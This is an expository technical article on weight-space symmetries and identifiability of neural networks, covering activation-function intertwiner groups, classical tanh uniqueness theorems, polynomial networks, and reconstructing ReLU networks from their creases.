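Leaky ReLU keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a fixed slope $s$, usually a small number such as 0.01. Positive rescaling still works, and the argument about creases still applies because the function bends at zero unless $s = 1$. But the test for negative factors has to change, because leaky ReLU doesn't send negative numbers to zero.

Suppose the slope on the negative side is $s = 0.1$ and a unit's incoming weight changes from 1 to $-1$. For the input 1, the unit's output changes from 1 to $-0.1$, so the outgoing weight would need a factor of $-10$ to compensate. For the input $-1$, the output changes from $-0.1$ to 1, so the factor would have to be $-0.1$. For a general slope $s$, the two factors are $-1/s$ and $-s$, which are equal only if $s^2 = 1$.

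Leaky ReLU therefore has the same group as ReLU unless its slope is 1 or $-1$. Godfrey and colleagues list only the slope of 1 as an exception, which makes the function linear and allows all of $GL(n)$. A slope of $-1$ gives the absolute value, and since $|-z| = |z|$, the sign of each unit is also free. Neither exception matters in practice, because leaky ReLU normally has a small positive slope. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (2024) gives a broader classification, in which matrices with one positive entry per row and column likewise correspond to functions that are linear on each side of zero.

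### Rescaling in deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, each hidden unit has its own scale factor. Rescaling a unit multiplies its incoming weights, and it also divides the weights through which the next layer reads it. A weight between two hidden layers therefore changes by the ratio of two factors. Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024), in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, write this as

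$$W_{jk} \;\to\; \frac{d_j}{d'_k}\,W_{jk}, \qquad b_j \;\to\; d_j\,b_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the factor of the unit that receives the signal and $d'_k$ is the factor of the unit in the previous layer that sends it. The network's inputs and outputs keep a factor of 1, since rescaling them would change the function. If we multiply the weights along any path from an input to an output, all the factors cancel.

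Rescaling one layer changes the coordinates in which the next layer's incoming weights are written. Suppose the running example's two hidden units feed into a second hidden layer, where one unit has incoming weights $(1, -1)$ and another has $(1, 1)$. These vectors are perpendicular. If we multiply unit 1 in the first layer by 10, they become $(0.1, -1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$, which are about 169 degrees apart. If we multiply it by 0.1, they become $(10, -1)$ and $(10, 1)$, which are only about 11 degrees apart. The function is the same in all three cases, so the angle is a poor measure of how similar the two units are. Incoming weights in the first hidden layer don't have this problem, because they multiply the network's inputs, whose coordinates stay fixed.

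This matters for software that reads weights directly. Tran and colleagues trained models to predict, from the weights of small image classifiers, how well each classifier would perform on new images. They tested the models on copies of the ReLU classifiers with randomly reordered and rescaled units, using factors as large as a million. As the range of factors grew, three methods that didn't account for scale became worse at ranking the classifiers, two of them by a large margin. A model that did account for scale remained stable. It was less flexible, however, because its linear layers could update a weight between two hidden layers only by multiplying it by a constant. Adding neighbouring weights together would have mixed quantities on unrelated scales.

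Batch normalization gives each ReLU unit two free scale factors instead of one, as Godfrey and colleagues note. It standardizes the unit's input across a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Standardizing removes any positive factor in the incoming weights, so one can rescale those weights without adjusting anything else. One can also multiply the gain and bias by the same positive factor and divide the outgoing weights by it.

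### What the proof doesn't cover

The proof identifies which matrices satisfy the intertwiner condition for every possible $z$ at a single layer. It does not show that the whole network's function determines its units up to order and scale.

A real network might never produce the values of $z$ that rule a matrix out. If the running example received only positive inputs, both ReLUs would always be active, and $M$ would work just as it did in the linear version. Two weight settings might also compute the same function without being related by a matrix at each layer. Some ReLU networks have such hidden symmetries, and separate identifiability theorems rule them out under certain conditions on the architecture and the weights.

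Tran and colleagues' proof, like the one above, establishes only which matrices commute with ReLU at a single layer. In their abstract, they claim to prove that every group of weight changes that preserves these networks' functions lies within the group of reorderings and nonzero rescalings. But in their conclusion, they write that ReLU networks may have other types of symmetry, and they leave finding the full group as an open problem.

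## Which changes of basis do other activation functions allow?

A continuous activation function that acts on each unit separately fixes the unit axes, unless its graph is a straight line. Along each axis, powers allow any nonzero rescaling, tanh allows only a change of sign, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows no change.

### Reducing the question to one number

Suppose a smooth activation function $\sigma$ satisfies the intertwiner condition $\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$. Entry $i$ of the condition is

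$$\sigma(a_i \cdot z) = \sum_j b_{ij}\,\sigma(z_j).$$

Each term on the right depends on only one coordinate, so differentiating the right side with respect to $z_j$ and then a different coordinate $z_k$ gives zero. Differentiating the left side the same way gives $a_{ij}a_{ik}\,\sigma''(a_i \cdot z)$, which must therefore be zero for every $z$. If $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$ were both nonzero, $\sigma''$ would be zero everywhere and $\sigma$ would be a straight line. So if $\sigma$ is not a straight line, each row of $A$ has at most one nonzero entry. Because $A$ is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one.

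This means that $A$ can only reorder the units and multiply each by a nonzero factor $c$. A factor $c$ works if there is a number $b$ with

$$\sigma(ct) = b\,\sigma(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This test gives the same groups that Godfrey and colleagues list for the logistic sigmoid, the Gaussian and powers. It also gives the groups for tanh, sine and GELU.

| Activation function | Allowed $A$ | Matching $B$ | Why |
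|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic sigmoid, $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ | Reordering | $A$ | At $t=0$ the test gives $\tfrac12 = \tfrac12 b$, so $b=1$. Since $s$ always increases, $s(ct)=s(t)$ forces $c=1$. |
| tanh | Reordering and sign flips | $A$ | For large $t$ both sides level off, which gives $b=\pm1$. Since tanh is odd and always increases, $c=\pm1$. |
| Sine | Reordering and sign flips | $A$ | Both sides must peak at 1, so $b=\pm1$. Their slopes at zero give $c=b$. |
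| Power, $z^d$ with $d \ge 2$ | Reordering and any nonzero scaling | Entries of $A$ to the power $d$ | $(ct)^d = c^d\,t^d$ |
| Gaussian bump, $e^{-z^2/2}$ | Reordering and sign flips | The reordering without the signs | At $t=0$ the test gives $b=1$. Then $c^2t^2=t^2$, so $c=\pm1$. |
| GELU | Reordering | $A$ | The slopes at zero give $b=c$ and the curvatures give $b=c^2$, so $c=1$. |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive scaling | $A$ | The crease argument above |
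| $\tanh(\lVert z\rVert)\,z/\lVert z\rVert$ | All of $O(n)$ | $A$ | See below |

GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal random number is smaller than that input. Its graph looks like a rounded ReLU, but the rounding removes the scaling symmetry. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.84 to 1.95, a factor of 2.3. Doubling it from −1 to −2 takes the output from −0.16 to −0.05, a factor of 0.3, so no single rescaling of the outgoing weight can correct for both. SiLU, which is $z\,s(z)$, also lacks the symmetry because, like GELU, it has nonzero slope and curvature at zero.

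A Gaussian activation has the same value at $z$ and $-z$, so flipping the sign of a unit's incoming weights and bias leaves its output unchanged, and the outgoing weights can stay the same. With tanh, the flip reverses the sign of the output, so the outgoing weights have to change sign too.

The function in the last row acts on the whole vector $z$ rather than on each unit separately. It keeps the direction of $z$ and changes its length from $r$ to $\tanh r$, so applying an orthogonal matrix before or after it gives the same result. No matrix outside $O(n)$ satisfies the condition. Very close to zero, the function leaves its input almost unchanged, which forces $B = A$. The function must then shrink $z$ and $Az$ by the same ratio. Since $\tanh(r)/r$ always falls as $r$ grows, $z$ and $Az$ must have the same length, so $A$ is orthogonal. Such a layer has no special axes, but lengths and angles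 in its activation space are still meaningful.

### The sigmoid's missing sign flip

According to the table, the sigmoid has a smaller group than tanh. This is strange because $s(z) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$, so a sigmoid network can be turned into a tanh network by adjusting its weights and biases. The two networks should therefore have equally many equivalent weight settings.

The table misses some of the sigmoid's because the intertwiner condition allows only matrices. The identity

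$$s(-z) = 1 - s(z)$$

contains a constant, which no matrix $B$ can produce. But the next layer's bias can absorb it. If a unit has outgoing weight $a$, then $a\,s(z) = a - a\,s(-z)$. One can therefore flip the sign of the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, and add $a$ to the next bias.

With a sigmoid, the running example gives $s(3) + s(-2) \approx 1.07$ for the input $(3, -2)$. Flipping unit 1 changes the expression to $1 - s(-3) + s(-2)$, which has the same value. This flip needs an output bias of 1, but the running example has no biases.

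Sine also allows changes that the table leaves out. Adding $2\pi$ to a unit's bias does not change its output, so the function determines the bias only up to multiples of $2\pi$.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give a general treatment of such identities. An affine symmetry of an activation function $\rho$ is a finite list of numbers $\alpha_s$, $\beta_s$, $\gamma_s$ and a constant $\zeta$ such that

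$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\rho(\beta_s t + \gamma_s) = \zeta \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where no smaller selection of the terms can combine into a constant. In other words, it is a network with one hidden layer whose output never changes. The sigmoid flip corresponds to $s(t) + s(-t) = 1$, and the tanh flip to $\tanh(t) + \tanh(-t) = 0$. The definition excludes identities whose right side varies with $t$, such as $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t$, which holds for ReLU, GELU and SiLU.

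An affine symmetry can involve more than two terms. Clipped ReLU, written $\rho_c$, is ReLU with a ceiling at 1, and it satisfies

$$\rho_c(t) = \tfrac12\rho_c(2t) + \tfrac12\rho_c(2t-1).$$

One unit can therefore split into two, and each of those can split again, which gives infinitely many networks of different sizes. Vlačić and Bölcskei also show that the identity can change a network without changing its size. Part of their example reduces to

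$$\rho_c(2t-1) + 8\rho_c(2t-2) \;=\; 2\rho_c(t-\tfrac12) + 7\rho_c(2t-2).$$

Both sides have two units and the same second unit, but the first unit reaches its ceiling at $t = 1$ on the left and $t = 1.5$ on the right. The intertwiner group of clipped ReLU contains only reorderings, and no reordering turns one first unit into the other.

### The uniqueness theorems of the 1990s

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, traces the search for symmetries to 1990, when Hecht-Nielsen observed that exchanging two hidden units preserves the network's function. In 1993, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen showed that exchanges and sign flips generate all the analytic symmetries of tanh networks. An analytic symmetry is a very smooth transformation of the weights that preserves the network's function for every weight setting.

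Sussmann had proved a sharper result in 1992, about individual weight settings. With one input and $h$ hidden units, the network is

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^h a_i\tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

Sussmann called a weight setting reducible if at least one of the following holds:

- some unit has outgoing weight $a_i = 0$;
- some unit has incoming weight $b_i = 0$, so its value is constant;
- two units have $(b_i, c_i) = (b_j, c_j)$ or $(b_i, c_i) = (-b_j, -c_j)$.

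Sussmann proved that two irreducible weight settings compute the same function if and only if exchanges and sign flips turn one into the other. He also proved that a setting is irreducible exactly when it is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

For an irreducible layer of three tanh units, there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to choose the signs and $3! = 6$ ways to order the units. No two combinations give the same weights, because that would require two units to be equal up to sign or one unit to have $b_i = c_i = 0$. So the fibre contains exactly $8 \times 6 = 48$ weight settings. With ten units it would contain about 3.7 billion settings, but there would still be no continuous path within the fibre from one to another.

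An irreducible tanh layer therefore has nothing like the rotational freedom of a linear one. If unit 2 responds to some feature in one of the 48 settings, a single unit responds to it in each of the others too, possibly with the opposite sign. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online research notebook, starts from the guess that nonlinear networks do have something like this freedom, which would be a good reason not to interpret single units.

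Minimality is essential here because if two units have the same incoming weight and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, so one can shift weight continuously from one unit to the other. Farrugia-Roberts works out the complete fibre of a reducible setting with a procedure that merges or removes redundant units, makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the units. Any two settings in such a fibre are connected by a path of straight segments. If half the units would be enough to compute the function, seven segments suffice.

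The paths work by using a redundant unit as a spare. Once its outgoing weight is zero, one can:

1. change its incoming weight and bias to match those of another unit, which has no effect on the output;
2. move the other unit's outgoing weight across to it;
3. set the other unit's incoming weight and bias to zero, which makes that unit the new spare.

Repeating this exchanges units gradually. A spare unit had the same effect in the linear running example.

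According to Farrugia-Roberts, Albertini and colleagues (1993) and Kůrková and Kainen (1994) extended Sussmann's theorem to more activation functions, and Albertini and Sontag extended it to certain recurrent networks, which feed their values back into themselves. Albertini and Sontag's papers include *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993).

Fefferman's theorem of 1994 was the first for networks with several hidden layers. The method is to let the input be a complex number. The function $\tanh(bx + c)$ becomes infinite at the points

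$$x = \frac{-c + i\pi(k + \tfrac12)}{b}, \qquad k \text{ any integer}.$$

These points form a vertical column in the complex plane. Its horizontal position is $-c/b$ and the gaps between neighbouring points are $\pi/|b|$, so these two values determine $b$ and $c$ up to a shared sign. In a deeper network, the points where later units become infinite cluster around each point where a unit in an early layer becomes infinite, and the pattern of clustering gives information about the layers.

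Fefferman needed fairly restrictive assumptions. Every unit had to connect to every unit in the next layer, and the biases within a layer had to be nonzero and different from one another. The ratio of two weights leaving the same unit also couldn't equal a fraction whose denominator was at most 100 times the square of the layer's width.

Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these assumptions. Their result requires that every unit contribute to the output and that no two units have the same inputs with identical weights and bias, or with all of those values negated. Any two such tanh networks that compute the same function have the same wiring and differ only in the labels and signs of their units, so the function determines even the number of layers.

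This follows from a more general theorem. Once the affine symmetries have been used to remove redundant units, they account for all networks that compute the same function if and only if the empty network is the only remaining one that always outputs zero. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU does not, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(t)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is always zero even though no affine symmetry simplifies it. Leaky ReLU, clipped ReLU and the absolute value also fail the condition. The uniqueness theorems for ReLU therefore need different methods.

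### Polynomial activations

With polynomial activations, the fibre can be much larger than the intertwiner group suggests. If each unit squares its input, the table allows only reordering and scaling. But the running example now computes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

For the input $(3, -2)$, the left side is $9 + 4$ and the right side is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{25}{2}$, both equal to 13. Any rotation of the two incoming weight vectors gives the same function, because $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is the squared length of the input. This happens only because the output adds the two squares with equal weight. The individual hidden values still change, and no matrix $B$ could restore them.

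Cubing removes the extra freedom. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove that a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and activation $z^r$ is unique up to reordering and scaling if

$$r \ge \frac{2n - k_2}{k_1 - 1}.$$

Here $k_1$ is the largest number such that any $k_1$ of the units have linearly independent incoming weights, and $k_2$ is the corresponding number for outgoing weights. The result requires $k_1 \ge 2$ and $k_2 \ge 1$. The running example has $n = 2$, $k_1 = 2$ and $k_2 = 1$, so $r$ must be at least 3. With a second output and an invertible $W_2$, $k_2$ would be 2, so squares would be enough.

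For deeper networks, Usevich and colleagues show that each pair of successive weight matrices can be checked separately, with a reduced number of inputs if an earlier layer is narrow. If every pair passes, almost every weight setting has only finitely many alternatives, apart from reorderings and scalings. When the layers never get wider from input to output, squaring is enough, except that a network with a single output needs a power of at least 3 in its last hidden layer. For other shapes, a power of at least $2n - 1$ in each layer is always enough, where $n$ is that layer's width. Both results assume no biases and at least two units in each hidden layer. Similar results hold with biases, but the general bound becomes $2n + 1$.

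"Finitely many" can still mean more than one. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that almost every weight setting is in fact unique, but they give an exception. Two networks with squaring activations both compute

$$\big((x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2,\; (x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2\big).$$

Two networks can compute the same function when the first hidden layer contains $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in one and $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$ in the other. The function of the whole network therefore doesn't determine whether its first units respond to the separate inputs or to their sum and difference, even though each pair of successive weight matrices is unique when considered alone.

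*Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proves the stronger result that, for very high powers and almost all weights in a network without biases, the fibre contains only reorderings and nonzero scalings. The proof uses the fact that if no two polynomials are multiples of each other, their $r$th powers are linearly independent for large enough $r$. Two networks with the same output must therefore have matching units in their last hidden layer, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. The identity above for squares shows how linear independence can fail when $r$ is small. If the widest hidden layer has 10 units, the theorem requires a power above 2,053, compared with 19 for the weaker result of Usevich and colleagues.

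Most polynomials don't allow scaling. For example, with $\sigma(z) = z^2 + z$, the test $\sigma(ct) = b\,\sigma(t)$ gives $b = c^2$ and $b = c$, so $c = 1$. Shahverdi and colleagues proved earlier that when the activation is a typical polynomial of high degree, a typical function comes from only finitely many weight settings. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) identifies those settings in several cases.

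Their theorem for one hidden layer of $n$ units covers almost all polynomial activations of a given degree of at least $7n^2$ with no constant term. For these activations, reordering the units is the only way to change the weights without changing the network's function if and only if every unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two units have the same incoming weights. For deeper networks, Kohn and colleagues prove the same result in three cases: when every hidden layer has one unit, when the degrees grow fast enough from layer to layer, and for specific activations such as $(z+1)^r - 1$ with $r$ large enough. The general case depends on a conjecture about linear independence, and these results all assume a network without biases. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) studies the same question for networks with residual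 connections.

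## When does a ReLU network's function fix its units up to order and scale?

With one hidden layer, a ReLU network's function almost always fixes its units up to order and positive scale. With more hidden layers, it depends on the weights. Nearly every architecture has some weight settings whose function fixes the units this far and others whose function leaves more undetermined. A weight setting is identifiable if the only weight settings that compute the same function are reorderings and positive rescalings of its units. Any other change to the weights that preserves the function is a hidden symmetry. Proofs of identifiability start from the creases that ReLU creates in the network's function.

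### Reading two units off a function

Suppose we can evaluate an unknown function of two inputs wherever we like, and we know only that a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units computes it. We find four flat pieces, which meet along the lines $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. The gradient, which lists the slopes in the $x_1$ and $x_2$ directions, is constant on each piece:

| | $x_1 < 1$ | $x_1 > 1$ |
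|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ | $(-1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ |

A unit with incoming weights $a$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $a \cdot x + b = 0$, so each line is the crease of one unit. The unit with its crease at $x_1 = 1$ has incoming weights $c(1, 0)$ and bias $-c$ for some nonzero $c$. The other unit has incoming weights proportional to $(1, 1)$ and zero bias.

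The jumps in the gradient give the outgoing weights. When a unit with outgoing weight $v$ switches on, the gradient changes by $va$. Crossing $x_1 = 1$ from left to right adds $(2, 0)$ to the gradient in both rows of the table, so we can take $a = (1, 0)$ and $v = 2$. The usual freedom to rescale means we could also take $a = (4, 0)$ and $v = \tfrac12$. Crossing $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ upwards adds $(-1, -1)$, so $a = (1, 1)$ and $v = -1$. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show in general that the slope perpendicular to a crease jumps by $v$ times the length of $a$. If several units share a crease, their jumps add up.

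The creases and jumps don't show which side of a crease is the active one. The term $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$ also has its crease at $x_1 = 1$. Crossing from left to right now switches the unit off, which takes away a gradient of $(-2, 0)$ and so again adds $(2, 0)$. This happens for every unit, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z.$$

Turning a unit around changes the function only by a linear term, and linear terms have no creases.

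So there are four candidates, one for each choice of active sides. They differ in their overall slope. In the bottom-left piece of the table, the gradient would be $(-2, 0)$ if we turned the first unit around, $(1, 1)$ if we turned the second around, and $(-1, 1)$ if we turned both. The measured gradient is $(0, 0)$, so both units are off there and the function is

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + c.$$

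Its value at any one point then gives the output bias $c$.

This last step can fail, even with two units. With a single input, the following holds for every $x$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \;=\; 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

Both sides are 0 up to $x = 0$, rise to 1 at $x = 1$ and stay there. But the unit with its crease at zero is active for positive inputs on the left-hand side and for negative inputs on the right-hand side. In general, flipping the signs of $a_i$ and $b_i$ for every unit $i$ in a group $J$ changes the function by $-\sum_{i \in J} v_i(a_i \cdot x + b_i)$. The output bias can absorb the constant part, so the function can be kept the same exactly when $\sum_{i \in J} v_i a_i = 0$.

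Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that a network with one hidden layer and one output is identifiable if it meets three conditions:

- every outgoing weight $v_i$ is nonzero;
- no unit's incoming weights and bias are a multiple of another's, so no two units share a crease;
- no combination of the vectors $v_i a_i$ with coefficients 0, 1 and $-1$ adds up to zero, apart from the one with all coefficients zero.

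The third condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since turning units around only involves coefficients 0 and 1. It holds automatically if the incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, as they are in the two-unit reconstruction. They can't be independent in a layer with more units than inputs, and checking every combination soon becomes laborious, since there are about 3.5 billion for 20 units.

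### Creases that bend

A unit in a second hidden layer has a crease too, but usually not a straight one. Take the running example's hidden layer, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and add a second-layer unit that reads them with weights 1 and 2 and has a bias of $-2$. It switches on where

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) = 2.$$

Where both inputs are positive, this is the slanted line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$, running from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Where $x_2$ is negative, it's the vertical line $x_1 = 2$, and where $x_1$ is negative, it's the horizontal line $x_2 = 1$. The crease therefore bends at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where it crosses the creases of the first-layer units. With more inputs, the creases are surfaces rather than lines, and the literature calls them bent hyperplanes.

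Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that, in general, a unit's crease bends exactly where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer. The result relies on an assumption about visibility, explained below, and excludes a set of networks with zero volume. When two creases cross, the one that bends therefore belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, the units are in the same layer. This makes it possible to sort the units into layers from how their creases cross.

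The bends also give the weights between layers. In the example, the slanted piece is perpendicular to $(1, 2)$ and the vertical piece to $(1, 0)$. The pieces give these vectors only up to scale, but crossing $x_2 = 0$ can't change the first component, so matching the first components fixes the relative scale. The difference, $(0, 2)$, is what first-layer unit 2 contributes when it is on. It equals that unit's incoming weights, $(0, 1)$, times 2, the weight from that unit to the second-layer unit. The bend at $(0, 1)$ gives the weight from unit 1 in the same way.

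A deeper crease also shows which side of an earlier crease is active. If unit 2 computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ instead, the vertical piece would lie above the line $x_2 = 0$ and the slanted piece below it. The last hidden layer has no later creases, so we have to determine its active sides from the overall slope, as in the two-unit reconstruction.

Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm that needs only the ability to query the network:

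1. Take long line segments through input space and search each one for points where the slope changes. These points lie on creases.
2. Around each such point, find more points on the same crease and fit a flat surface to them.
3. Test whether the surface is still a crease far away from the starting point. If it is, the unit belongs to the first layer, and the equation of the surface gives its incoming weights and bias up to a factor that may be negative.
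4. Follow the remaining creases to their bends, and work out the next layer's weights and the missing signs of the layer before.

They report recovering the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The experiments cover only some of the cases in the theorem, which applies at any depth.

### What the reconstruction assumes

One of the two assumptions in Rolnick and Körding's theorem is that the function's slope changes across every crease. This assumption fails where an entire later layer is off. If the second-layer unit in the example were the only one in its layer, the function would be constant wherever that unit was off, and the first-layer creases would be invisible there. The algorithm only needs the creases to be visible in the part of input space that it uses.

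The other assumption is that the creases of any two connected units cross. If they don't, there is no bend from which to calculate the weight between those units.

The theorem shows that two weight settings that both satisfy the assumptions and compute the same function must agree, up to order, scale and the active sides in the last hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar point out that it does not rule out another setting that violates the assumptions and still computes the same function. To show that a function fixes its units, one must also rule out such a setting.

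They close the gap in two steps. First, they restrict attention to generic weights, meaning that creases meet without special coincidences and that a product of weight matrices has the highest rank its shape allows, even after any selection of hidden units is deleted. Almost all weight settings are generic in this sense. Second, they show that for generic weights, the function alone determines whether its creases are all visible and whether those in adjacent layers cross in the required way. So if one generic setting meets both conditions, every generic setting with the same function does too.

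The rank condition then determines which side of its crease each unit in the last hidden layer is active on. Reversing the active sides of some of those units would leave the function unchanged only if a certain product of weight matrices were zero, which it isn't for generic weights. The rank condition is necessary because Ramakrishnan gives a three-unit network that meets the crease conditions of an earlier theorem but still has an equivalent network with the active sides of its units reversed.

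Grillo and Montúfar's second step deals with weights that are not generic. These form a set of lower dimension, so only a small part of the generic weights can compute the same functions as they do. Removing that part leaves generic weights that are identifiable among all weights.

### Which architectures have identifiable weights?

The first general results concerned networks that never get wider from input to output. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) construct, for each such architecture, a network whose only equivalents are its own reorderings and rescalings. Their abstract describes reordering and rescaling as the only function-preserving weight transformations for these architectures. This is true of transformations that must preserve the function at every weight setting, since one identifiable setting rules out any other transformation,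 but it doesn't imply that every setting is identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar describe the result more narrowly, as uniqueness among generic weights for architectures whose input and hidden layers have at least two units.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that, for any architecture in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. They build a network one layer at a time, choosing each new layer so that its creases cross all those of the previous layer. The new units have positive incoming weights and a large negative bias, so each one switches on somewhere along every ray from the origin through non-negative values, which are the only values a ReLU layer outputs. Neither adding a layer nor making a small enough change to the weights removes the existing crossings.

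Their theorem and Phuong and Lampert's left out architectures that first widen and then narrow to below the input width, such as three inputs followed by hidden layers of five and two units. Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem covers these, showing that an open set of identifiable weights exists whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Grillo and Montúfar let the creases of each layer run almost parallel through a region without meeting, and point one unit the opposite way from the rest so that at least one is always on. The next layer's creases then cut across all of them. The condition on input width makes geometric sense, because with a single input the creases are isolated points and never cross.

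Their proof also repairs a weakness in the 2023 construction, which made the creases cross but did less to keep the crossings visible in the final function. Grigsby and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for all architectures with at least two inputs, even though Ramakrishnan's example contradicts one of the lemmas used to prove it.

Other work starts from a particular weight setting. According to Grillo and Montúfar, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which two networks with non-increasing widths and the same function must have the same weights up to order and scale. Their examples include networks that Phuong and Lampert's theorem doesn't cover. Stock and Gribonval (2023) give conditions for local identifiability, meaning that the only nearby weights that compute the same function are rescalings. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for networks with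 one hidden layer. Distant weights may still compute the same function, for example with some units turned around.

### "Some weights" and "almost all weights"

"Most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not weight settings. Several claims about weight settings are easy to confuse with one another, and they have very different consequences for a trained network.

**Some weights are identifiable.** A single example is enough to prove this. It rules out any symmetry beyond reordering and rescaling units that works for every weight setting, but it doesn't establish whether other networks of the same shape are identifiable.

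**An open set of weight settings is identifiable.** Each setting in the set has a small ball of identifiable settings around it, so the set has positive volume, and weights drawn at random from a normal distribution have a nonzero chance of landing in it. That chance could be one in a billion, since the theorems give no lower bound.

**A dense set of weight settings is identifiable.** This means that every weight setting has identifiable ones arbitrarily close to it. However, a dense set can have zero volume. For example, the rational numbers are dense in the real numbers, but a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. Even an open, dense set can have a very small volume.

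**Almost all weights are identifiable.** The exceptions have zero volume, so random weights from a continuous distribution are identifiable with probability one.

Ramakrishnan's main theorem is that the identifiable weights of a network with one hidden layer are dense. The proof implies a stronger result, that almost all weights of such a network are identifiable, for any number of outputs. Each of the three conditions fails only where one of finitely many polynomials in the weights equals zero, and the set of such weights has zero volume.

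Of these claims, only this one carries over to a trained network without a separate check. Even so, training isn't a random draw and could move the weights into the exceptional set, for example if someone prunes a unit by setting its outgoing weights to exactly zero. The theorem still covers two units whose incoming weights and biases are almost proportional, but anyone measuring the function with a small error might be unable to tell them apart.

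The "almost all" claim is false for deeper networks. If a second-layer unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative, the unit never switches on and small changes to them have no effect, so hidden symmetries also occur on a set of positive volume. Whether a given deep network is identifiable therefore depends on its weights. Grigsby and colleagues consider it computationally impractical to check this by examining the creases, so they measured something easier.

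### Counting the directions that change the function

The functional dimension of a weight setting is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. To estimate it, one computes the derivative of each output with respect to each weight and bias at many inputs. These derivatives form a matrix with one column per weight or bias, and the functional dimension is the highest rank this matrix can reach over all choices of inputs.

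The running example has six weights. With ReLU, the function depends on the two vectors $v_1a_1$ and $v_2a_2$, which contain four numbers, so its functional dimension is 4. The other two dimensions are the scale factors of the two units. Without an activation function, the function depends only on the product of the two layers' weights, which has two entries, so the functional dimension is 2 and the other four dimensions are those of $GL(2)$.

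Each hidden ReLU unit has a free scale factor, so the functional dimension can't exceed the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem implies that every architecture with input and hidden widths of at least two reaches this maximum for some weights. Where the functional dimension is lower, the weights and biases can usually be varied continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the network's function.

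Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random networks reach the maximum dimension. Their networks had one output and hidden layers of equal width. They drew the weights from a normal distribution whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, a standard way to initialise ReLU networks, and gave the biases a small random spread. For each architecture, they generated 5,000 networks and evaluated each one at 100 times as many random inputs as the maximum dimension. The smallest networks had five inputs and three hidden layers of five units. These have 95 weights and biases and a maximum dimension of 80, so each was evaluated at 8,000 inputs.

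When the number of inputs equalled the width, these shares of networks reached the maximum:

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Two extra hidden layers cut the share more than tenfold at every width. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that activity varies more from unit to unit in deeper networks, so more units stay off or hide the creases of earlier layers.

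The benefit of width seems to come from the additional inputs. When they kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly. This fits their explanation that two creases can miss each other more easily in a low-dimensional input space and are very likely to cross in a high-dimensional one.

In the architectures where many networks reached the maximum dimension, the dimensions of the others clustered at values spaced one network width apart. A unit that is never active would lower the dimension by twice the width, and two connected units that are never active together would lower it by one. Neither explains the spacing, and its cause is still unknown.

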